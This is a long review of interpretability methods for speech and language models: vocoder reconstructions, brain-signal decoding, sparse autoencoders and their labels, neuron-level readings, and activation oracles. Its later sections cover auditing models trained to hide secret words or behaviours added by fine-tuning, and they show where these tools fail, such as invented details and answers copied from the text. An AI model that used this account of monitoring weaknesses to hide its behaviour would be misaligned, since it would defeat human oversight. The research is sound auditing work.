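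Vocoders leave detectable traces in the speech they generate. A classifier in *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms* (2023) could identify which vocoder design had produced a recording, and Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023) used such traces to detect fake voices in *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*. But in the BigVGAN test, a linear classifier distinguished resynthesized speech from real speech with only 58% to 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

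These results apply to spectrograms of real recordings. A spectrogram rebuilt from a deep layer is blurrier, and a neural vocoder might turn the blur into a typical voice. None of these studies measured this effect, but one could measure it by blurring real spectrograms until their error matches that of the layer's reconstruction and then running the vocoder on them.

A probe on the layer itself avoids synthesis. Zhou and colleagues averaged each recording's states over time and trained classifiers to name the speaker. With 20 speakers, the classifiers were right 92.0% of the time at the last encoder layer of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, and 94.8% at the last layer of WavLM, a general speech model. With 98 speakers, accuracy for WavLM fell from about 97% in early layers to 76% in late ones. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) probed a larger Whisper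 model with 32 encoder layers. Its probes worked best in deep layers, identifying the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25, accent with 97.0% at layer 22, and clean versus noisy speech with 90.0% at layer 27. The noisy set also included recordings that were difficult for other reasons, so the last probe may have detected more than noise.

These results conflict with the fading voice less than they seem to. They come from different models, and they rely on averages over whole recordings, whereas Li and colleagues rebuilt each frame separately. If a voice shifts each frame's state by a tenth of the ordinary variation between frames, a single frame reveals almost nothing about the voice. Averaging 400 independent frames reduces the variation by a factor of √400 = 20, so the shift becomes twice as large as the remaining variation. Real frames are not independent, so the gain is smaller,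 but a voice can still be nearly inaudible frame by frame and easy to recover from the whole recording.

The third control is an untrained recognizer, which shows what the architecture does before it has learned anything. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to identify 40 speakers from single frames. The classifiers did worse on the late layers of two trained models, wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, than on models with random weights, which suggests that training made speakers harder to identify from those layers. In the random models, accuracy rose with depth, which Mohamed and colleagues tentatively attribute to later layers averaging over more of the recording.

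Li and colleagues report none of these controls. They show that a voice becomes hard to recover from single frames of a deep layer, but not how much of that loss comes from their synthesis. If speech synthesized from an untrained copy of their recognizer lost the voice just as quickly, training could not be the main cause of the loss.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the direction of the test with an encoding probe, which predicts a speech model's states from known properties, such as the speaker and the speech sounds, and measures how much worse the prediction gets when one of them is left out. The probe needs no synthesizer, but it can only test properties that the researchers thought to include.

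### By ear or by measurement

Listeners can miss information in audio that a model could use. Zhou and colleagues asked 45 listeners to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two voices were. Two full-range clips of the same speaker scored 4.44, but the score fell to 1.24 when the clips contained only frequencies above 8 kHz. Full-range clips of two different speakers scored 2.29. Yet a classifier could pick the right speaker out of 100 about half the time using only the band between 20 and 24 kHz. The filtered clips sound unnatural, which may have lowered the listeners' ratings.

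In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) split the compressed states of three audio autoencoders into dictionary features and trained linear classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from those features. They measured pitch with a pitch tracker and loudness as average signal energy, and used spectral centroid, the energy-weighted average frequency, as a proxy for timbre. Accuracy was 75% to 87% for pitch, 17% to 63% for loudness and 17% to 46% for timbre.

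They also changed features and ran the result through the audio decoder. The targeted property changed while the others stayed largely the same, but the experiment did not include a listening test. They also did not separate the feature's effect from the decoder's response to an unusual input, so it is unknown how much of the change came from the decoder.

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem because it uses no audio decoder. The team extracted dictionary features from Whisper and HuBERT, another speech model, and interpreted them mostly by measurement, using labeled recordings, classifiers and average spectrograms. They also inspected the recordings that activated features most, and had a captioning model describe them. The captioner had its own prior and described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking", probably because its training data consisted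 mainly of music and other sounds. Changing Whisper's behavior gave better evidence. Adjusting 100 features cut the rate at which Whisper falsely detected speech in recordings without speech from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

In Singh, Cherep and Maes's *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), participants heard three clips that activated a feature and chose the best of several proposed labels. The clips were real music, so no decoder could have added anything to them. An AI model and audio classifiers proposed the labels, because listening to ten ten-second clips for each of 655 features would take 18 hours.

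Codec studies mostly rely on measurements. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, found that the first codebook of the SpeechTokenizer codec holds mainly linguistic content and very little about the speaker, while speaker identity is clearest in the fourth. They also converted tokens into speech attributes and back, using the codec's ordinary output as a reference, as in copy synthesis, to separate the codec's artifacts from those introduced by the conversion. They scored the results only with automatic metrics.

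Other methods replace the learned vocoder with something simpler. *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (2021) averages a layer's activity and stretches it to the length of the waveform. Glazer and colleagues pass Whisper's middle layers to its own text decoder. This avoids an invented voice but introduces a language model's bias toward plausible words.

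*Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (McCallum and Grierson, 2026) measured how closely the activity of each unit in the decoder of RAVE, a music synthesizer, followed pitch and tempo. The average correlation with pitch was 0.45 for pure tones but 0.20 for natural audio. For tempo, it was 0.76 for simple pulses and 0.20 for natural audio. The baseline, with shuffled labels, was about 0.09. A demonstration with pure tones can therefore make a decoder look much easier to interpret than it is on music. The study did not include a listening test or measure how much of the decoder's sound comes from its prior.

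### Speech from brain signals

*MindVoice* shows how good speech can sound when little of it comes from the signal. Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from people listening to English stories, including MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. One path predicts what the person heard, and Whisper turns that prediction into text. Another estimates the voice, and a pretrained speech generator reads the text in that voice. The table compares the full system with two altered versions and with FESDE, an older method. A model predicted the quality ratings.

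| System | Sound quality, 1 to 5 | Similarity in meaning | Similarity of voice | Spectral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindVoice | 4.35 | 0.441 | 0.777 | 0.445 |
| Without the voice path | 4.35 | 0.441 | 0.732 | 0.458 |
| Noise instead of MEG | 3.98 | 0.110 | 0.319 | 1.061 |
| FESDE | 1.41 | 0.219 | 0.331 | 0.187 |

With noise as input, MindVoice still sounded far better than FESDE did with real brain data, although it produced only fixed short phrases. Sound quality is therefore almost no evidence of decoding. Similarity in meaning fell by three quarters, which is evidence that MindVoice does use the MEG signal. The evidence that it recovers the voice is weaker, because 94% of the voice similarity score remained without the path meant to recover the voice.

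Spectral error misleads in the opposite direction. FESDE has the lowest error because it produces smooth, averaged spectrograms, but speech recognition transcribed most of its output as short, meaningless fragments. Bao and colleagues warn that their own system can hallucinate considerably. Their comparisons don't include a run with the true text and voice, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from the generator.

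The reference audio can also be synthetic. *Brain2Speech-Net* (Chandra, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used implant recordings from a person with ALS who can no longer speak intelligibly. There was no usable speech to train on, so the researchers had a speech generator, VITS, read the sentences the person had tried to say. Their system also uses the VITS decoder, so a close match to the reference partly reflects the shared generator and can't show that the system recovered the person's own voice.

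Checking the words is more informative because the researchers know the intended sentences. The system got 47% of the words wrong in new sentences. Twenty listeners rated its intelligibility at 3.34 out of 5, but a clear sentence with the wrong words could earn a good rating.

Chandra and colleagues also tested systems that first decode text and then have VITS read it aloud, which gives a rare estimate of how much error the synthesizer adds. In one system, 19.7% of the words in the decoded text were wrong. After VITS read the text aloud and Whisper transcribed the audio, 22.9% were wrong. When VITS read the correct sentences, Whisper's transcripts still had 2.5% of words wrong. Synthesis and transcription together added only about three percentage points, so most of the errors were already in the decoded text.

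## Dictionary features and the labels written for them

Some of the audio studies split a model's states into dictionary features instead of using a vocoder. Researchers do the same with language models, where the method involves two translations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first splits an activation into features, and a language model then labels them. People reading the results usually see only the labels.

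### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE is a small network that expresses an activation h as

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + e

The d's are fixed directions that the SAE has learned, and together they form its dictionary. The SAE computes the z's from h, and nearly all of them are zero. The term b is the same for every input. Everything except e makes up the reconstruction, and e is the error, the part of h that the reconstruction misses. The SAE is trained to keep e small with few z's above zero.

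*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time. The dictionaries have more directions than the activations have numbers because of the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at once. If that is right, a good SAE could recover the network's own concepts.

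The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared length of e to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

An SAE can have a high reconstruction score and still omit important information. For example, if an activation is (3, 4, 1) and the dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1). The SAE has captured 25/26 of the squared length, or 96%. But if a later layer uses the third number to select the language of the answer, the reconstruction has lost the information that layer uses.

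### What is in the error

In the toy case, the error is the part of the activation along the missing direction, so it is a linear function of the activation. We can therefore look for missing features by checking how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation. In 2024, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reported that a linear map predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. It also reported that larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same contexts as smaller ones.

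The other half of the error, the nonlinear part, seems to be different in kind. A new SAE trained on it reconstructed it less well and gave less interpretable features than one trained on the linear part. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that the original SAE itself introduces some of the nonlinear error, while the linear error looks more like something the SAE left out. If this hypothesis holds, a bigger dictionary won't remove all of the error.

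### Putting the reconstruction back

Researchers test how an SAE's error affects the model's output by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and running the remaining layers. In 2024 tests on every layer of a language model, this changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Judging the error by its size alone would therefore underestimate its effect. This may be because the error falls along directions that later layers use, while most random directions barely affect those layers.

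Papers often report the damage from replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction in a way that makes it look small. They compare it with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. The SAE has then "recovered" (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss. But a rise from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls from e⁻², about 14%, to e⁻³, about 5%.

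Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the damage from inserting an SAE into a model by how much training it would undo. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, who has worked on scaling SAEs, basically agreed. Neel Nanda thought the point seemed true but said that converting the damage to compute is difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find. He guessed that SAEs could still be useful tools.

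The problem grows when researchers try to explain a whole computation. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as identifying features and then working out the circuits through which they interact. Each reconstruction in such a circuit has its own error, and a later feature may depend on that error more than on any labeled feature. An attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what, therefore needs to include the error as an unlabeled input. Leaving it out would make the explanation look complete when part of the cause is unknown.

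### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. They then gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these three found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which strictly limits the number of active features for each input, found 99.9% of them.

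With a more realistic mix of common and rare directions, all four types reached an FVE of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. In this experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all the times any direction is active, so an SAE can score well on average while missing the rare directions that someone looking for rare behavior would need.

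The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, the dictionary directions were frozen. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This second version came close to fully trained SAEs on every test, scoring 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.87 against 0.90 for labels.

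A cosine of 0.8 allows a lot of learning, though. A direction can keep that cosine with its starting value and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen target at right angles to it. For comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The dictionaries that never moved are the better control, and their results vary more by test:

- Their FVE was 0.58, far below the 0.85 of the trained SAE.
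- They matched the trained SAE at 0.70 when a classifier had to recognize a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most useful feature. Guessing gives 0.50.
- They scored 0.57 to 0.62 on targeted edits, against 0.72 to 0.74. These edits try to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there.

Passing the concept test is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. The other two tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones, but by less than one would hope. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs, and TopK's success in the simpler experiment shows that SAEs can find the right directions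 under some conditions.

Another check is to train an SAE twice from different random starts. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can seem converged while the directions from two runs are barely more alike than those in random dictionaries. A researcher who labels a feature at that stage may be describing one training run rather than the model.

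### Writing a label and marking it

Labeling 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so Korznikov and colleagues used a typical automated procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe what the texts had in common.

Labels based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives an example from a single neuron, which can be labelled in the same way. The neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic*, but weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. The label "the *Titanic*" therefore fits the strongest examples but not many of the weaker ones.

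*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score a feature's label. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score depends on how closely the predictions correlate with the real activations. In detection, which takes less compute, the model only judges which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

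Korznikov and colleagues scored labels by detection, using 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. Suppose that 20 of the 50 activating texts mention the *Titanic* and the other 30 are about other voyages. A judge who relies on the label "the *Titanic*" gets those 20 and all 50 random texts right. The label therefore scores 70%, although it misses 60% of the texts that activate the feature.

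A label that is too broad can score even higher. Suppose a feature responds only to the *Titanic*, but its label is "ships". In a million texts, 10,000 might mention ships, and 1,000 of those might mention the *Titanic*. The judge gets all 50 activating texts right, and fewer than 1% of the random texts mention a ship, so the expected score is over 99%. But if someone used this label to search the million texts for ones that activate the feature, 90% of the results would be false positives. The test would need texts about other ships to expose this problem.

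### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested how labels score when the model has no learned computation to describe. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

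In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

The noise control points to an explanation. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, and a random layer doesn't necessarily scramble the pattern. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a matrix W gives

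W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions are different, but the same few z's are active. An SAE can find these z's and a language model can label them, because they mostly stand for particular tokens. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers also keep this sparse structure and may strengthen it.

The labels for the random models can still be correct. A feature that responds only to the token "dog" deserves the label "dog" whether or not the network has learned anything. The baseline shows that a high average score is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned to compute. As Heap and colleagues explicitly say, it does not show that the trained model lacks such features.

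They also found a measure that does distinguish the trained model from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if one token accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight tokens account for equal shares. It rose with depth in the trained model, as expected if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random models, it stayed lower and lacked this rise. However, entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated tokens also scores 3 bits.

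The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A concept such as a knight fork is not tied to one token, so a random network can't get it from the input as easily as a concept that is.

### When the label describes only the input

All three scoring methods test when a feature is active, but people often want to know what it does. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of features in four language models by turning up features for ten topics, including coffee, chess and snow. If a label correctly describes a feature's effect, turning up the "coffee" feature should make the model write about coffee. They used 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a haiku, that could lead to any of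 the topics.

The logit lens generally did better than SAEs and the other methods. Bhalla and colleagues partly attribute this to errors in SAE labels. The topics also helped the lens, since most are single words and each lens direction is built from a token. Strong interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

A label can also describe a feature's input accurately but leave out its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. From the inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics.

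### Reading neurons instead

If neurons are readable, researchers could drop the first of the two translations. A neuron in an MLP computes one number, a, and adds that number times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_n w_n

A sum over neurons has no error term, unlike an SAE's sum, because the neurons are part of the model. But it leaves out what attention adds, so it doesn't fully describe an activation.

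Researchers moved away from individual neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, the automated labeling project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't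 contain "iy". Labeling tools reported other mixtures by mistake. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give a reason to discount weak activations in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the *Titanic* neuron's response to steam engines hardly affects the output, a label can leave out steam engines without losing much of importance.

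Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways. A judge given the description could tell activating texts from random ones with 95% accuracy, but this test, like detection, misses labels that are too broad. In a stricter test, they removed a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron is strongly active. In the third test, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the agents had found inputs that drive the neuron, but, as with feature visualization, these are not necessarily the inputs that usually activate it.

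inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the claim about weak activations on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each one needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models in each of four ordinary, single-network families needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per label, reading 286,000 labels would take more than three days, and that would cover a single token.

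Explaining one choice a model makes may take far fewer units than preserving everything it does with a token, which is much harder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. It also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one of the main arguments for training an SAE.

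inneratom-ai's other objection concerns mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

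Reading what a neuron does still requires a translation layer. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but they read the neurons' output with the J-lens, which is itself noisy. They also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, so their evidence does not come from the lens alone.

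Labels also depend on the texts used to write them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior. Ordinary text may contain few examples of such behavior. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado", which a label written from a sample without tornadoes would have missed.

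For safety work, a label is useful if it leads people to the right neuron. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons using their descriptions, strongest examples and J-lens readouts. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

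## Language models that answer questions about activations

Feature labels are written to answer a question chosen in advance, usually "When is this feature active?" A researcher auditing a model often wants to know something else, such as whether the model is treating a prompt as a test or which secret word it was trained to avoid. Since 2024, researchers have built verbalizers, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer such questions in English. The answers read equally well whether or not the activations support them, so much of the later research has tried to determine where the answers come from.

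### Putting an activation in a prompt

A language model's layers can process any vector of the right length, even one that isn't the embedding of any token. A researcher can therefore give one model, the verbalizer, a prompt containing a placeholder token such as "?", and replace the placeholder's embedding with an activation from the target, the model under study. Attention copies information from the placeholder to later positions, and the verbalizer answers as if the activation had been a word.

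Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this without training the verbalizer, which is usually a copy of the target. It can insert the activation at any layer. As Li and colleagues explain, researchers usually try every layer and count a question as answered correctly if any of the outputs contains the right answer. This rule is generous, because a 32-layer model that guessed independently at each layer, with a 5% chance of being right each time, would pass 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, of the time. With one fixed pair of layers, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of factual questions fell from 0.38 to about 0.1.

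LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt also introduced in 2024, fine-tunes the verbalizer on examples that each contain an activation, a question and an answer. To know the right answer, its creators give the target a prompt that fixes some property of its behavior. A language model then writes the questions and answers. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents such paradoxes. The training prompts therefore already contain the answers.

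### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training so that one verbalizer could handle many kinds of question. Their oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of added weights. Instead of replacing the placeholder's embedding, they add the activation v to the placeholder's vector h after the oracle's second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

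The method adds the activation v to the oracle's existing vector h, because replacing h made activations grow too large during training. It first scales v to the length of h, which lets the oracle accept activations from different layers without adjustment but removes information about the activation's strength. If h is (3, 4), with a length of 5, then v = (0, 50) and v = (0, 100) are both scaled to (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9) in either case.

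The oracles train on about a million examples. Some are LatentQA's questions about the target's instructions, and some are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the remaining 60% or so, which can be made from any text, the oracle receives up to 20 consecutive activations and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

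### Facts that the prompt does not contain

The best evidence for oracles comes from information that exists only in the target's weights. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food and board game. They gave a fine-tuned model a prompt like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked an oracle for her favorite food. The prompt contained only her name, and the oracle had trained only on the original model, which had no information about her.

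For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained copy of the model to about 14% with the full training, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute, so always giving the same answer would be right 3% to 5% of the time. By that standard, 14% is a modest success and 35% is a clear one. The best possible score is unknown. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge may not be firmly present in their activations.

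Oracles can also recover tendencies that fine-tuning introduces. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models trained for the game Taboo, each of which gives hints for a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects internal states. In another test, they gave the oracle the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and the original on the same harmless prompt. The oracle identified that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, and it matched a specialized method that needed separate tuning for each task.

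### Privileged information

Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To test whether earlier benchmarks required privileged information, they took six kinds of factual question from them, such as which currency a country uses. They gave a LatentQA verbalizer the target model's activations and gave an ordinary copy of the same model only the input text.

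They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15, and then gave an ordinary model the reconstruction and the question. This is text inversion, answering by recovering the input rather than by reading anything further about the model's state. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as the share of questions answered correctly:

| Question | LatentQA verbalizer | Input text only | Reconstructed text only |
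|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage on average. The activations contained enough of the text that the verbalizer could have got the same score by text inversion, but the experiment doesn't prove that it works that way.

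A high score on such a benchmark is therefore ambiguous. Suppose the input mentions the United States and the verbalizer answers "dollar". It may have read "dollar" in the target's state, or it may have recovered only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training. Both models learned the same facts, so the answer is the same either way. Fine-tuning the target on the false claim that Americans pay in pesos could separate the two cases. A faithful verbalizer would then answer "peso", while one that relies on text inversion would still answer "dollar".

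Li and colleagues did something similar with their own set of invented people, which Karvonen and colleagues later used as a model for theirs. In the first version, each person's attributes fit the stereotypes associated with their name, and the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes and trained a new target on them, the LatentQA verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than those the target had learned. With made-up names and attributes, both the LatentQA verbalizer and Patchscopes scored zero in every category.

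The last result is the least surprising, since a verbalizer would have to produce words that weren't in its training data. Li and colleagues also ran the more telling reverse experiment, in which they trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up world. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but the LatentQA verbalizer was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the made-up words can only have come from the verbalizer, because the target was never trained on them.

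A verbalizer can also report inferences that the model never made. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself. Its answer would then be wrong about what the model believes, even if the user is Irish.

### Keeping the text the same

Karvonen and colleagues' results show that oracles can do more than text inversion, since recovering the text would not reveal Maria Silva's favorite food. The cleanest control keeps the text identical and changes only the model. Bersia and Gaintseva did this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), using Taboo models built on Qwen3-8B. They asked each model for a hint but forced it to give a neutral response such as "I understand". An ordinary oracle still recovered the secret word well from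 models trained to be helpful with hints. In a similar test, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that verbalizers trained by reconstruction named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions in identical text.

Oracles did much worse when the difference lay in the model's reasoning rather than its weights. Researchers who tried the released oracle for Qwen3-32B wrote pairs of problems, such as one about a rectangular swimming pool that gave the length and width in one version and only the area in the other. They found neutral phrases that occurred in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to", gave the oracle the activations over those words, and asked whether information was missing. The answers should have differed between versions if the oracle could read the model's situation, but it gave the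 same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never identified what was missing.

An oracle's answer can also change simply because earlier text changed. In another test, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 and was about to reconsider. The researchers edited its earlier reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead of using an algebraic identity. The oracle again received activations over the same tokens, and its answer correctly changed from algebra to digits. But the phrase "units digit" came just before those tokens, and attention could have carried it into their activations. Keeping the tokens identical rules out copying from them, but the oracle could still have picked up the answer from text further back.

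### Vague answers and confident errors

In the same tests, about half of the oracle's answers on a varied set of reasoning problems were vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is uncertain about its calculation" is hard to prove wrong and gives little information about the problem. When asked for specifics, the oracle often made them up. When asked for the result of an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true result was 138 or −8,369. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, it described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

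The oracle could answer some questions without an activation. When the researchers asked about topics that Qwen3 censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations than when it did, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship. If the researchers hadn't tested it without activations, its answers would have looked like hidden knowledge read from the target.

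The oracle did better in other tests. When the researchers steered the model slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the model's text could. It also beat a text-only baseline at explaining why a model was about to backtrack, though only about 5% of its answers were correct, specific and impossible to infer from the preceding text.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these models invent details, using last-token activations from 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Asked for the patient's name, an activation oracle invented one in 99% of cases and a LatentQA verbalizer in 90%. The oracle got the name right 1% of the time. It got the patient's sex right 99% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that received no information about the patient. An oracle's reliability can therefore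 vary greatly between questions about the same activation, and the wording of its answers does not show which ones are reliable.

Their alternative first reconstructs the text from the activation without seeing the question. A separate model then answers from the reconstruction alone. This cut invented names to between 6% and 10%, but it recovered the right name at most 3% of the time, so the improvement comes from leaving names out. The method also makes text inversion, previously a hidden shortcut, the stated goal. A reader can inspect the recovered text, but the training does not reward reporting privileged information.

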